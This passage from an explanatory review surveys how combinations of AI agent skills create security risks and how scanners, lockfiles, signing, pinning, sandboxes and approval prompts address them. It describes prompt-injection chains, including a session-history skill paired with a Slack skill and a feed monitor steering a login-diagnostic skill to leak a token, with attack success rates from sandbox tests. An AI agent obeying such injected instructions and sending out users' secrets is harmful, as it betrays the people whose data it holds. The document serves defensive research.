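| Sensitive consumption | A shared file or variable that the receiving skill runs, puts in a command, treats as instructions or uses as a web address |
| Input reachability | A path that lets untrusted content influence another skill |
| Target hand-off | A path from a skill that finds targets to one that acts on them |
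| Decision hand-off | A path from a skill that gives a verdict to one whose actions the verdict covers |
| Permission mismatch | A call to a skill whose declared permissions are unknown or broader than the caller's |
| Undeclared capability | A single skill that does something its own declaration leaves out |

### A graph of three skills

Suppose a user has the backup and debugging skills that share a cache folder, plus an invented research skill that summarises web pages. The scanner would record roughly this:

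| Skill | Reads | Writes | Sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Login keys and cloud credentials | An archive in the shared cache | Nothing |
| Debugging | Recent files in the shared cache | Nothing | Those files, to a public website |
| Research | Web pages | Summaries in the project folder | Nothing |

Only the backup and debugging skills share a location, so the file rules produce one arrow, from backup to debugging. Because the debugging skill collects recent files without referring to the archive by name, the scanner finds this match only if its optional folder matching is on, and it gives the arrow low confidence. The data exfiltration rule then finds a one-step path from credentials to a public website.

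So far this is only a candidate. The scanner sends it to a second model, the verifier, with excerpts from both skills. The verifier checks four conditions:

- **Producer:** the backup skill really does write credentials to the folder.
- **Consumer:** the debugging skill uses what it finds there.
- **Linkage:** the agent can pass the archive along in normal use, without the user choosing that file.
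- **Consequence:** publishing the archive goes beyond what the user authorised.

The verifier must support each condition with a quotation from the skills' files, and the scanner discards any quotation it can't find in them. Here all four conditions hold. If the debugging skill made the user pick each file, the linkage condition would fail and the scanner would drop the candidate.

The graph contains only skills, so in the sales-report example it would leave out the email server through which customer data could leave.

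### Results on SCR-Bench

For their main test, Gandhi and colleagues adapted SCR-Bench, a benchmark Xie and colleagues built to measure how often agents do harm by combining skills. The adapted version has 1,325 sets of skills, of which 668 are risky and 657 are harmless.

| Method | Risky sets caught, of 668 | Harmless sets flagged, of 657 |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 | 9 |
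| SkillsGuard, language model, lower threshold | 663 | 214 |
| Language model without a graph | 657 | 362 |
| SkillsGuard, pattern rules | 551 | 71 |

The scanner's precision was 98.7% and its recall 99.6%. A language model that simply read all the files caught almost as many risky sets, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The graph and the verifier therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms. SkillsGuard is a weak point of comparison because it rates a folder of skills as a whole and doesn't trace connections.

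The researchers also switched parts of the scanner off, using the 267 risky sets for capability flow and authorization confusion and 218 harmless sets:

| Version | Recall | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Model-proposed arrows, without the hand-off rules | 98.9% | 7.0% |
| Both | 99.2% | 7.0% |
| Both, plus the verifier | 95.4% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules found 146 of the 267 risky sets. They caught none of the 117 authorization-confusion pairs, so all 146 must have come from the 150 capability-flow pairs, a recall of 97% for that mechanism. When the model proposed arrows, the fixed hand-off rules added less than one risky set on average.

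The main result may also slightly overstate how well the scanner works. With the verifier on, the scanner missed about 12 of these 267 sets on average over five runs, but only 3 of all 668 in the main test.

### How closely the rules match the test

The target hand-off rule covers almost exactly the kind of pair that makes up SCR-Bench's capability-flow cases. The decision hand-off rule covers any skill that the deciding skill adds to the agent's set, which closely resembles the trust-transfer cases. These cases make up 401 of the 668 risky sets, so most of the test involves a skill that is harmful on its own.

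Gandhi and colleagues point out that their rules refer to general roles and capabilities, so they should apply to other skills. The fixed rules also raised no alarms on 100 pairs assembled from unrelated cases, which counts in their favour. But those pairs were easy to clear, because a target hand-off requires the two skills to have something in common, such as shared vocabulary. A developer's real skills often deal with the same projects and files. Only 10 of the 657 harmless sets paired ordinary skills from a public repository.

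The scores are good evidence that the scanner recognises the mechanisms SCR-Bench was designed around, but much weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar combinations. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest on one benchmark, the only public one with labelled cases involving several skills.

### Two combinations among 1,587 public skills

The field test used 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner treated each skill in turn as new and all the others as already installed. Three analysts from outside the research team reviewed the candidates that the verifier had accepted, and they confirmed two combinations. The scanner had reported none of the four skills involved when it checked them individually.

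One combination pairs a skill that searches past Claude Code sessions with another developer's skill that posts to Slack. Old sessions can contain private information as well as text from outsiders, such as an issue the agent once read. The history skill can bring both back into the agent's context, and the agent could then use the Slack skill to send the private information out. The language model proposed the arrow between these two skills. The fixed rules had not produced one because the skills share no file or variable and don't mention each other.

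The other combination pairs a feed monitor with a skill that diagnoses login problems and can access a stored token. Text in a feed can influence which address the agent tells the diagnostic skill to contact, so the skill may send the token to a stranger. The diagnostic skill is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Both skills are in the same repository, so their maintainers could have reviewed them together.

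Gandhi and colleagues tested both combinations in a sandbox with fake secrets. The table shows how often the attack worked:

| Combination | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Session history and Slack | 2 of 12 runs | 7 of 12 runs |
| Feed monitor and login diagnostic | 5 of 12 runs | 6 of 12 runs |

In its other ten runs with the Slack combination, GPT-5.2-Codex recognised the injected instruction, refused to follow it and told the user. The agents ran with shell commands approved in advance, so these rates may not apply to more cautious set-ups, or to the newer models that have since succeeded both of those tested.

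### More than a million pairs

If we count each pair once instead of in both orders, the number of pairs in the field test is

1,587 × 1,586 ÷ 2 = 1,258,491

On SCR-Bench, the scanner flagged 9 of 657 harmless sets, or about 1.4%. The same rate across all these pairs would produce around 17,200 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 2,900 hours. With only two real combinations to find, the scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 630,000 pairs for half of its alarms to be correct.

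The rate in the field was presumably far below 1.4%, since most pairs of skills have no arrow between them for a rule to follow. But the rate is unknown because Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many candidates the verifier and the analysts rejected.

Checking pairs is much more manageable for one user. Twenty installed skills form 190 pairs, and adding another skill creates only 20 new ones. At a false alarm rate of 1.4% per pair, checking those 20 would produce a false alarm about a quarter of the time, which is annoying but tolerable. Clearing every combination in advance would be much harder for a registry, because the 85,000 skills on ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs, before counting groups of three.

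### Checking capabilities and labels

SkillReact, from Wang, Qian and colleagues, searches each skill for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It then combines the capabilities of two skills and compares them with ten forbidden patterns, without looking for connections between the skills. A skill that only reads files and a skill that only uses the network each pass alone, but together they match the pattern for data exfiltration. The check takes less than a millisecond per installation.

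Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 matched no pattern on their own. Those 651 skills formed 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%). A human reviewer then judged 200 of the pattern matches. After weighting for how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks. Many of the rest came from misread prose, since the search could count a phrase like "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handles credentials. That estimate depends on a single reviewer, who had already seen two language models' verdicts.

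SkillReact's pair count also leaves out the 869 skills that matched a pattern on their own. The debugging skill in the cache example would be one of them, because it both reads and uploads files. The tool's quick installation check warns only when a new skill completes a pattern that the installed skills didn't already match. A user whose skills already cover all eight capabilities would get no further warnings from this check, although a slower mode still lists risky pairs.

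*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses labels differently, marking the risks in each skill's output and the sensitivities of its input. Nine policies define which labels are dangerous together. For instance, one policy links a skill that outputs unchecked outside text to a skill that runs shell commands. This avoids testing every combination, but it can't find a type of attack that no policy describes.

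Among the 2,500 most downloaded ClawHub skills, the researchers found 499 with at least one risky link. They drew an edge between any two of these skills that share a type of risk, whether or not one can pass anything to the other, which produced a network of 75,373 edges. They interpret this density as evidence that the risk is systemic, but the network seems to show mostly how many skills have the same label. For example, it has 28,441 edges for "fact poisoning", in which manipulative content ends up in an agent's memory or settings. That is exactly the number of pairs that 239 skills can form, as we would expect if the researchers had joined every skill with that label to every other.

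### Following the data

*ColluSkill* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChainGuard, which is closer to Gandhi and colleagues' scanner. ChainGuard is designed to compare a new skill with everything already installed and look for files, variables, context or triggers that one skill produces and another uses. It checks both directions, since the new skill may supply the data or receive it.

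They split each of 200 malicious programs across three innocent-looking skills and tested ChainGuard on them. Without information about the installed skills, ChainGuard let 69.0% of the attacks through. With that information, it let 22.5% through and still passed 99.5% of harmless workflows. This is strong evidence that this information helps against deliberate splitting, but the test doesn't show how well ChainGuard would find accidental combinations like the backup and debugging skills.

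KnotScryer, a detector by Li, Fu and colleagues, applies a stricter test before drawing an arrow from one skill to another. The agent must be able to read the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input, the data types must be compatible, and the skills' files must contain evidence for all of this. KnotScryer then searches for paths that take private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation.

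Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, KnotScryer found 13 dangerous chains, and all 13 worked with GLM-5.1 in at least one agent framework. Without the requirement that the agent can read a skill's output, the number of chains rose to 126, but only 40.0% of attack attempts worked. One false connection came from a skill that writes its results to a log no other skill receives.

KnotScryer doesn't cover shared files or environment variables, so it would miss the backup and debugging pair. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner covers both files and variables, and the two methods would probably find different problems in the same set of skills.

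Few outsiders can compare these tools directly. SCR-Bench and SkillsGuard are public. Guo, Chen and colleagues offer SkillProbe as a web service, but Gandhi and colleagues couldn't obtain an implementation of SkillProbe, SkillReact or ChainGuard for their comparison. Gandhi and colleagues plan to release their own scanner once their paper is accepted.

### How common are dangerous combinations?

The methods give wildly different answers:

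| Method | Possible pairs | Reported as risky | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact, before human review | 211,575 | 47,075 pairs | 4.5 |
| SkillReact, projected from human review | 211,575 | 8,600 pairs | 25 |
| KnotScryer, popular skills | 563,391 | 13 chains | 43,000 |
| KnotScryer, all skills studied | 92,446,003 | 612 chains | 151,000 |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 1,258,491 | 2 pairs | 630,000 |

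Some of KnotScryer's chains may include more than two skills, so its rates are approximate. The larger differences arise because SkillReact counts pairs that have the elements needed for harm, while Gandhi and colleagues required a traceable path, a verifier's approval and confirmation by analysts.

The two field findings are a minimum, because nobody knows how many dangerous pairs the scanner missed. Its recall on SCR-Bench doesn't carry over to skills that look nothing like the benchmark's. The findings show that such combinations exist among popular skills that people wrote in good faith. The number of exposed users is still unknown, because hardly anyone installs skills from all 75 repositories and Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how often people install these pairs.

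Li, Fu and colleagues' own comparison suggests that strict methods miss many usable links. They built a simple label-matching tool inspired by SkillProbe, and it produced 829,462 links among the same 1,062 popular skills. They tested a random 500 with GLM-5.1, and the attack worked for 40.8% on the Hermes framework and 1.6% on OpenCode. If the sample is representative, even the OpenCode rate implies around 13,000 usable links, compared with the 13 chains KnotScryer reported. Many of these attacks may succeed simply because the agent obeys injected instructions, which would work with almost any skill that can do damage.

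That makes dangerous combinations hard to count, because with such an agent nearly any skill that reads outside content is dangerous when combined with nearly any skill that can take actions.

### What the installed files cannot show

The same skills can be safe in one task and harmful in another. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 690 matched cases in which the attack and the harmless version have identical skills installed and differ only in how the agent's work flows between the files. A checker that reads only the installed skills has to give both versions the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

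Their own detector also uses the user's task. It examines the internal activity of a language model that has read the task and the skills but hasn't yet acted. It caught between 93.0% and 97.2% of the attacks, depending on the model, with false alarms on about 4% of the harmless versions. However, many of the cases could be classified correctly from the workspace text alone. In a synthetic test where the researchers reassigned the symbols, the detector did little better than chance. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

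A static check can't determine how the model will behave either. The scanner would report the same path through the history and Slack skills for both models in the sandbox test, although one of them sent unauthorised messages much more often than the other.

Checking skills together still misses content and code that arrive after the scan. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner also can't match a shared file whose name a skill computes while running, unless the language model happens to propose the connection.

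Runtime monitoring can use some of this missing information. When the debugging skill is about to upload a file, a monitor can check whether the file is the backup archive, whether the destination is public and whether the user asked only for help with a bug. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) tested defences on 33 malicious skills that interfere with other skills. Tools that compared skills or intercepted actions at runtime gave partial to strong protection, while static review of single skills did not cover this type of attack.

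A monitor still has to decide which transfers the user would accept. Yu and colleagues simulated one that could hold back a limited share of requests. On average across seven models, 17.2% of attacks still succeeded, and the monitor let through 46.7% of legitimate requests. Developers would probably switch off a monitor that held back more than half of their agents' legitimate requests.

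## Which controls reduce the risk, and what does each leave open?

Even if developers can't rule out every dangerous combination of components in advance, they can make one less likely and limit the damage. Controls can apply when an author publishes a component, when someone installs it, while the agent uses it, and after something goes wrong.

### Publication: manifests and version checks

Jia and colleagues propose that registries require a typed manifest that separately lists the skills, packages and services a skill depends on, with a source and version for each. The report-writing skill's manifest would name the charting skill, and the charting skill's manifest would name the plotting package, so an installer could follow the chain without interpreting prose. Of the skills with dependencies, 22.42% get packages only through other skills, and users of those skills would benefit most.

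The proposed manifest also has a field for clusters of skills that depend on one another. An installer could then block a skill if another in its cluster was missing or incompatible, much as npm has blocked conflicting "peer" packages since version 7.

A manifest contains only what the author declares. Attackers would leave out anything they wanted to hide, and honest authors forget things, so a registry would still need to compare the manifest with the skill's files.

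Once a registry has version numbers, it can compare them with a vulnerability database, though this finds only flaws that someone has reported. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend running the check when a skill is published, because most of the affected ClawHub skills already had a public CVE at that point and few authors fixed the problem later. They also advise registries to discard alerts about packages that a skill never loads, and to rank flaws in a skill's own scripts above dependency alerts.

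Reviewing every release would also be practical for registries. In Gandhi and colleagues' field test, a language model took a median of 5.3 seconds to review a skill's instructions, and the review and later validation together used roughly 6,500 tokens per skill. Checks at ClawHub, Tessl's registry (which Snyk scans) and NVIDIA's catalogue of verified skills currently cover only each one's own listings. Gandhi and colleagues suggest a common marketplace under a neutral organisation, but point out that it still couldn't guarantee the safety of the combinations that users install.

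### What a signature proves

To sign a release, a publisher computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the files and signs that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed the files and that they have not changed since. The signed files may still be malicious or badly written.

The axios attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and npm account, so they could probably have signed their release with any key stored there. The imitation of Paperclip could also have carried a valid signature under its lookalike name.

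In February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace didn't require authors to sign their skills, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* by Bhardwaj. As future work, Bhardwaj proposes a system in which authors sign with an existing online identity and a public log records each release. A company that watched the log could spot a release under its name that it hadn't made.

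Package registries have also made stolen accounts less useful to attackers. *Package manager trends* (2026) reports that npm introduced staged publishing and put restrictions on tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Packagist, the main registry for PHP, made published versions immutable, and PyPI began rejecting new files for old releases. These rules don't cover a skill that a registry links to on GitHub.

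### Installation: running the files that someone reviewed

A lockfile with content hashes lets users check that the files they install are the ones someone reviewed. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, writes a lockfile that records each skill's version, its hash and the capabilities the user allows. The tool recomputes the hashes before installation, and a mismatch means that the files or the lockfile have changed.

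SkillFortify chooses which skill versions to install by solving a set of yes-or-no constraints. An installation may contain only one version of each skill, must include every dependency, and must not include a conflicting skill or one that needs a forbidden capability. The solver took a median of 27 milliseconds on artificial graphs of 1,000 skills. For real skills, missing information is a harder problem than speed, because most skill authors don't declare the dependencies the solver needs to know about.

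A team that had hashed the Paperclip imitations before 11 July would have noticed the attacker's change to the setup document. Hashing would not have flagged AIR's brand-landingpage skill, because AIR changed only the web page that the skill directed agents to read.

Package managers have become stricter about hashes. According to *package manager trends*, pnpm now stops if a package doesn't match its recorded hash and rejects lockfile entries without one. The Python tool uv enforces hashes when a project requires them, and refuses sources that offer only MD5, an obsolete hash.

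A company can also keep approved copies of packages on a private mirror and block its agents from public registries. The agents could not then pick an unreviewed package, and they would keep access if an author deleted a repository. But the company would have to bring in security fixes itself.

### The dispute over pinning

Pinning can block security fixes as well as malicious updates. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured both effects in npm by simulating how the dependencies of packages and GitHub projects would have changed over 12 months, once with the projects' own version rules and once with every direct dependency pinned. They measured exposure to malicious updates by counting "floating" dependencies, which accept a range of versions.

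Pinning direct dependencies helped much less than its supporters might expect. The average project had 432 floating dependencies without pinning and 428 with it, because most of them were transitive and other people chose their version rules. In the statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of floating dependencies by roughly

e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln n)

where n is the number of components in the dependency graph. This gives:

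| Components in the graph | Effect of pinning direct dependencies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% fewer floating dependencies |
| 100 | 12% fewer |
| 498 | About the same |
| 1,000 | 6% more |

Pinning can increase risk in npm because of how npm handles version conflicts. If two packages accept a range of versions of a third, npm can often install one copy that suits both. If one of them requires an exact old version, npm may install two copies, each with its own floating dependencies. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning to have little effect there.

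Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the average number of outdated dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. The simulation assumed that nobody updated a pin by hand all year, so a team that reviews its pins every month should do better, though many teams don't do this. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses the term "stale pin" for a release that requires an old version of a dependency when a newer one was available.

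Despite their paper's title, He and colleagues advise application developers to commit a lockfile, which also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. Only 44.21% of the GitHub projects in their data did so. They object to pinning direct dependencies alone, and that objection doesn't conflict with the case for running exactly the code someone reviewed. That case seems decisive for agents, since a review means little if the next installation can bring in different code. But the lockfile has to cover the whole dependency graph, and somebody has to update it regularly.

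The lockfile also has to be in the project where the packages are installed, because npm ignores the lockfile of a package that another project imports. A lockfile in the charting skill's folder works if the agent installs packages from that folder, but not if another project imports the charting code as a package.

As a compromise, a package manager can enforce a minimum release age, ignoring any version younger than, say, a week so that others have time to discover malware. pnpm and Yarn added such a setting in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Even a one-day delay would have kept out the malicious versions of axios and Nx, which were online for three or four hours. A week's delay wouldn't have kept out the malicious version of event-stream, which survived for more than two months. The setting also delays urgent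 security fixes unless the developer makes an exception.

He et al. also simulated a collective defence, in which the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pin their dependencies and review every update. The defence reduced the average spread of an attack by 30%, or by 76% if npm let packages pass their lockfiles on to users. The simulation assumes that these maintainers review updates immediately and catch every malicious one.

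### SkillFortify's guarantee

Most scanners look for signs of danger. SkillFortify also tries to prove that a skill can't exceed the permissions it declares. It considers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell, and gives the skill one of four levels of access to each: none, read, write or admin. It infers these levels from the skill's contents. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. A skill passes if

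inferred access ≤ declared access

for every resource. The proof is short. If the inference never understates what the skill does, then actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access, so a skill that passes stays within its declaration.

The guarantee therefore depends on the inference, which covers only behaviour that is visible in the skill's files and that the tool models. If the charting skill declares no network access, SkillFortify would flag a web address in its script, but it could miss an address that the script reads from another file while running. Bhardwaj places such cases outside the theorem. The comparison also needs a declaration, which the skill format doesn't require. A skill that declares access to files and the network can pass the check and still upload the user's files.

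SkillFortify doesn't enforce the limits while a skill runs. Bhardwaj specifies a sandbox that would, but leaves building it and analyzing skills in combination to future work.

In a test on 540 generated skills, the tool caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 benign ones. It caught none of the eight that exploited a clash with an internal package's name and only four of the eight with lookalike names, because neither trick can be detected without a list of legitimate names. Real benign skills often use the shell and the network, so they would probably cause some false alarms. Bhardwaj expected a check on data flows to find attacks that pattern matching missed, but reports that it found none.

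SkillFortify also computes a trust score from 0 to 1. With the default weights, a publisher's verified identity and a clean analysis count for 0.3 each, and community use and a clean history for 0.2 each. An unsigned skill with no users therefore scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if it has no findings and no recorded incidents. That score qualifies it for the level called "community verified", so a company shouldn't admit skills based on that label.

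### Use: limiting what the agent can do

Gandhi and colleagues advise companies to give an agent only the access that each task requires, and to enforce those limits while the agent runs. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 264 of the ClawHub skills with confirmed coding flaws and found that 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code. An attacker who got one command to run in such a skill could steal the secret. A sandbox that blocks access to either the secret or the network would prevent this.

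Separate credentials limit the damage further. If the email server's token allows sending but not reading, an attacker who controls the server can't search old messages, and the developer can cancel that token without disrupting anything else. Software can undermine this separation by letting a project's settings decide where credentials go. pnpm has gradually stopped project-level settings from redirecting credentials.

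Limits on outgoing traffic can block unknown addresses, and would probably have stopped the script in AIR's test from reporting to AIR's server. They do little about traffic to an approved destination, such as Slack in the combination that Gandhi and colleagues found, because the agent needs Slack for legitimate messages.

In Li, Guo and colleagues' paired experiment, starting programs without a shell stopped most of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded, and it required no change to the skills. It does not fix flaws in the skills' own scripts, so the researchers also recommend checking input as soon as it enters a skill. Skill authors can easily get such checks wrong. Four of the cases the researchers reproduced in a sandbox had home-made defences, such as a restricted environment for running code, and carefully written input bypassed all four. Agent makers can also remove passwords and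 keys from a script's output before the model reads it.

None of these limits determines whether the user would want specific data sent to a specific person, so the agent's software needs to ask the user to approve the transfer and show them the recipient and the content. An instruction in SKILL.md to "ask first" is much weaker, since a prompt injection can make the agent ignore it.

### Fixes that researchers tested

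Gandhi and colleagues tested repairs for 55 weaknesses in popular skills, 53 in single skills and two in combinations of skills. For each weakness, a language model recommended a replacement skill, a change to the skill or a change to the agent's settings. The researchers replayed their attack three times, refusing any approval the attack needed, and checked separately that the skill could still do its normal job.

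| Fix | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Edited instructions and changed settings | 20 |
| Edited instructions only | 17 |
| Replacement skill only | 13 |
| Edited code only | 4 |
| Replacement skill and changed settings | 1 |

Of the 55 fixes, 47 blocked the attack in all three trials and preserved the task, while six gave partial protection. The researchers couldn't test the other two because the sandbox's network restrictions kept them from installing the replacements.

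This is encouraging, especially since many of the fixes only required editing a few instructions. But the researchers replayed attacks they had written before the fixes existed, and an attacker who knew about a fix could try to get around it. Analysts had also rated 41 of the 53 single-skill weaknesses as low in severity.

The fix for the Slack combination shows how much the choice of component can matter. The original skill sent messages through shell commands, which the user had approved in advance. Gandhi and colleagues' tool considered eight replacements:

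| Control on sending | Replacement skills |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Optional review of a draft | 1 |
| An instruction to ask for confirmation | 2 |
| Approval by the agent's software | 2, one of which works only with OpenClaw |

The tool chose the last compatible skill, which was published by Slack. This skill sends messages through an MCP tool with its own permission, so the user can require approval for Slack messages and keep the standing approval for shell commands. The skill that reads old conversations can still bring an injected instruction into the agent's context. The user then has to recognise a bad message when the approval prompt appears.

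### Response: finding, disabling and replacing

When someone reports a malicious component, a company needs to know which of its agents have it. If the company has a bill of materials for each agent, it can trace dependencies back from the component to every skill that relies on it. Jia and colleagues recommend an audit command for skills, like npm's for packages, that would report vulnerable dependencies in this way. They found that existing skill managers can install, update and remove skills but don't systematically warn about vulnerable dependencies.

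An inventory with exact versions can also show which agents an attack did not affect. After the axios attack, a company with good lockfiles could have checked whether any agent had installed one of the two malicious versions. Without such lockfiles, it might have had to treat every agent that ran an installation during those three hours as compromised.

Bhardwaj argues that such inventories would also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage supply chain risk. The Act dates from 2024, before the skill format existed, so it doesn't specify what an inventory of skills should contain.

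Removing a listing doesn't disable installed copies, so the company has to block the component on its own machines. Blocking by hash misses edited copies. Li, Guo and colleagues advise registries to group near-duplicate skills so that one fix or alert covers the whole group. A company could also use these groups to look for edited copies.

The company then has to replace every credential the agent's account could read, including any the skill had no reason to use. It should do this from a clean machine, or the malware may capture the new credentials too. Replacing a credential stops further use of the old one but doesn't recover emails or customer records the attacker has already copied.

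### An admission decision for the sales-report agent

Suppose the developer's employer must decide whether to allow the report-writing skill, the charting skill, the plotting package and the email server. The reviewer starts by listing everything the agent will load, because the developer chose only two of these four parts. The list may still omit something the agent is instructed to fetch only in unusual cases.

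The reviewer then stops the agent from copying the charting skill from a public repository. The company stores one copy, records its source and hash, and edits the report-writing skill to use that copy, so the agent runs the files under review. The company will miss later fixes to the original unless somebody checks for them.

Next, the reviewer scans and reads both skills, perhaps using OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 as a checklist. The charting script puts the graph's title into a shell command. The reviewer finds no safer skill that draws the required graphs, so has a colleague change the script to pass the title as a separate argument. The title "Sales & costs" now appears correctly, and a harmless test command in the title doesn't run. An attack that nobody thought to test might still work.

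For the plotting package, the reviewer chooses releases at least a week old, checks them for known CVEs and locks the entire dependency graph with hashes. The company installs these releases once, in advance, so the agent never needs to download packages during a task. An attacker could still have hidden malicious code in a release that has looked harmless for months.

The reviewer now considers the parts together, because an instruction injected through a customer's message could lead the agent to email data out. The agent needs both the messages and email for this job, so the reviewer restricts what it can do with them. The sandbox exposes only the sales folder. The charting script receives monthly totals without names or addresses, has no network access, and starts without a shell. An injected instruction could still alter the report's text.

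The email server is the hardest part to approve because its code runs on a small company's computers, where the reviewer can't inspect it or lock its version. The reviewer rejects it and instead uses a tool, provided by their own employer's mail system, that can send only to a fixed list of colleagues. This removes one outside company that could have copied every message, though a colleague on the list might still receive something they shouldn't.

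Finally, the reviewer requires a person to approve each email after seeing its recipients, text and attachments. The agent sends only one report a month, so the developer has time to read it, though this would be tiresome with an agent that sends 50 emails a day. The review covers only the recorded versions, so any update must be reviewed again. If the developer approves an email without opening the attachment, customers' details could still reach the whole list.
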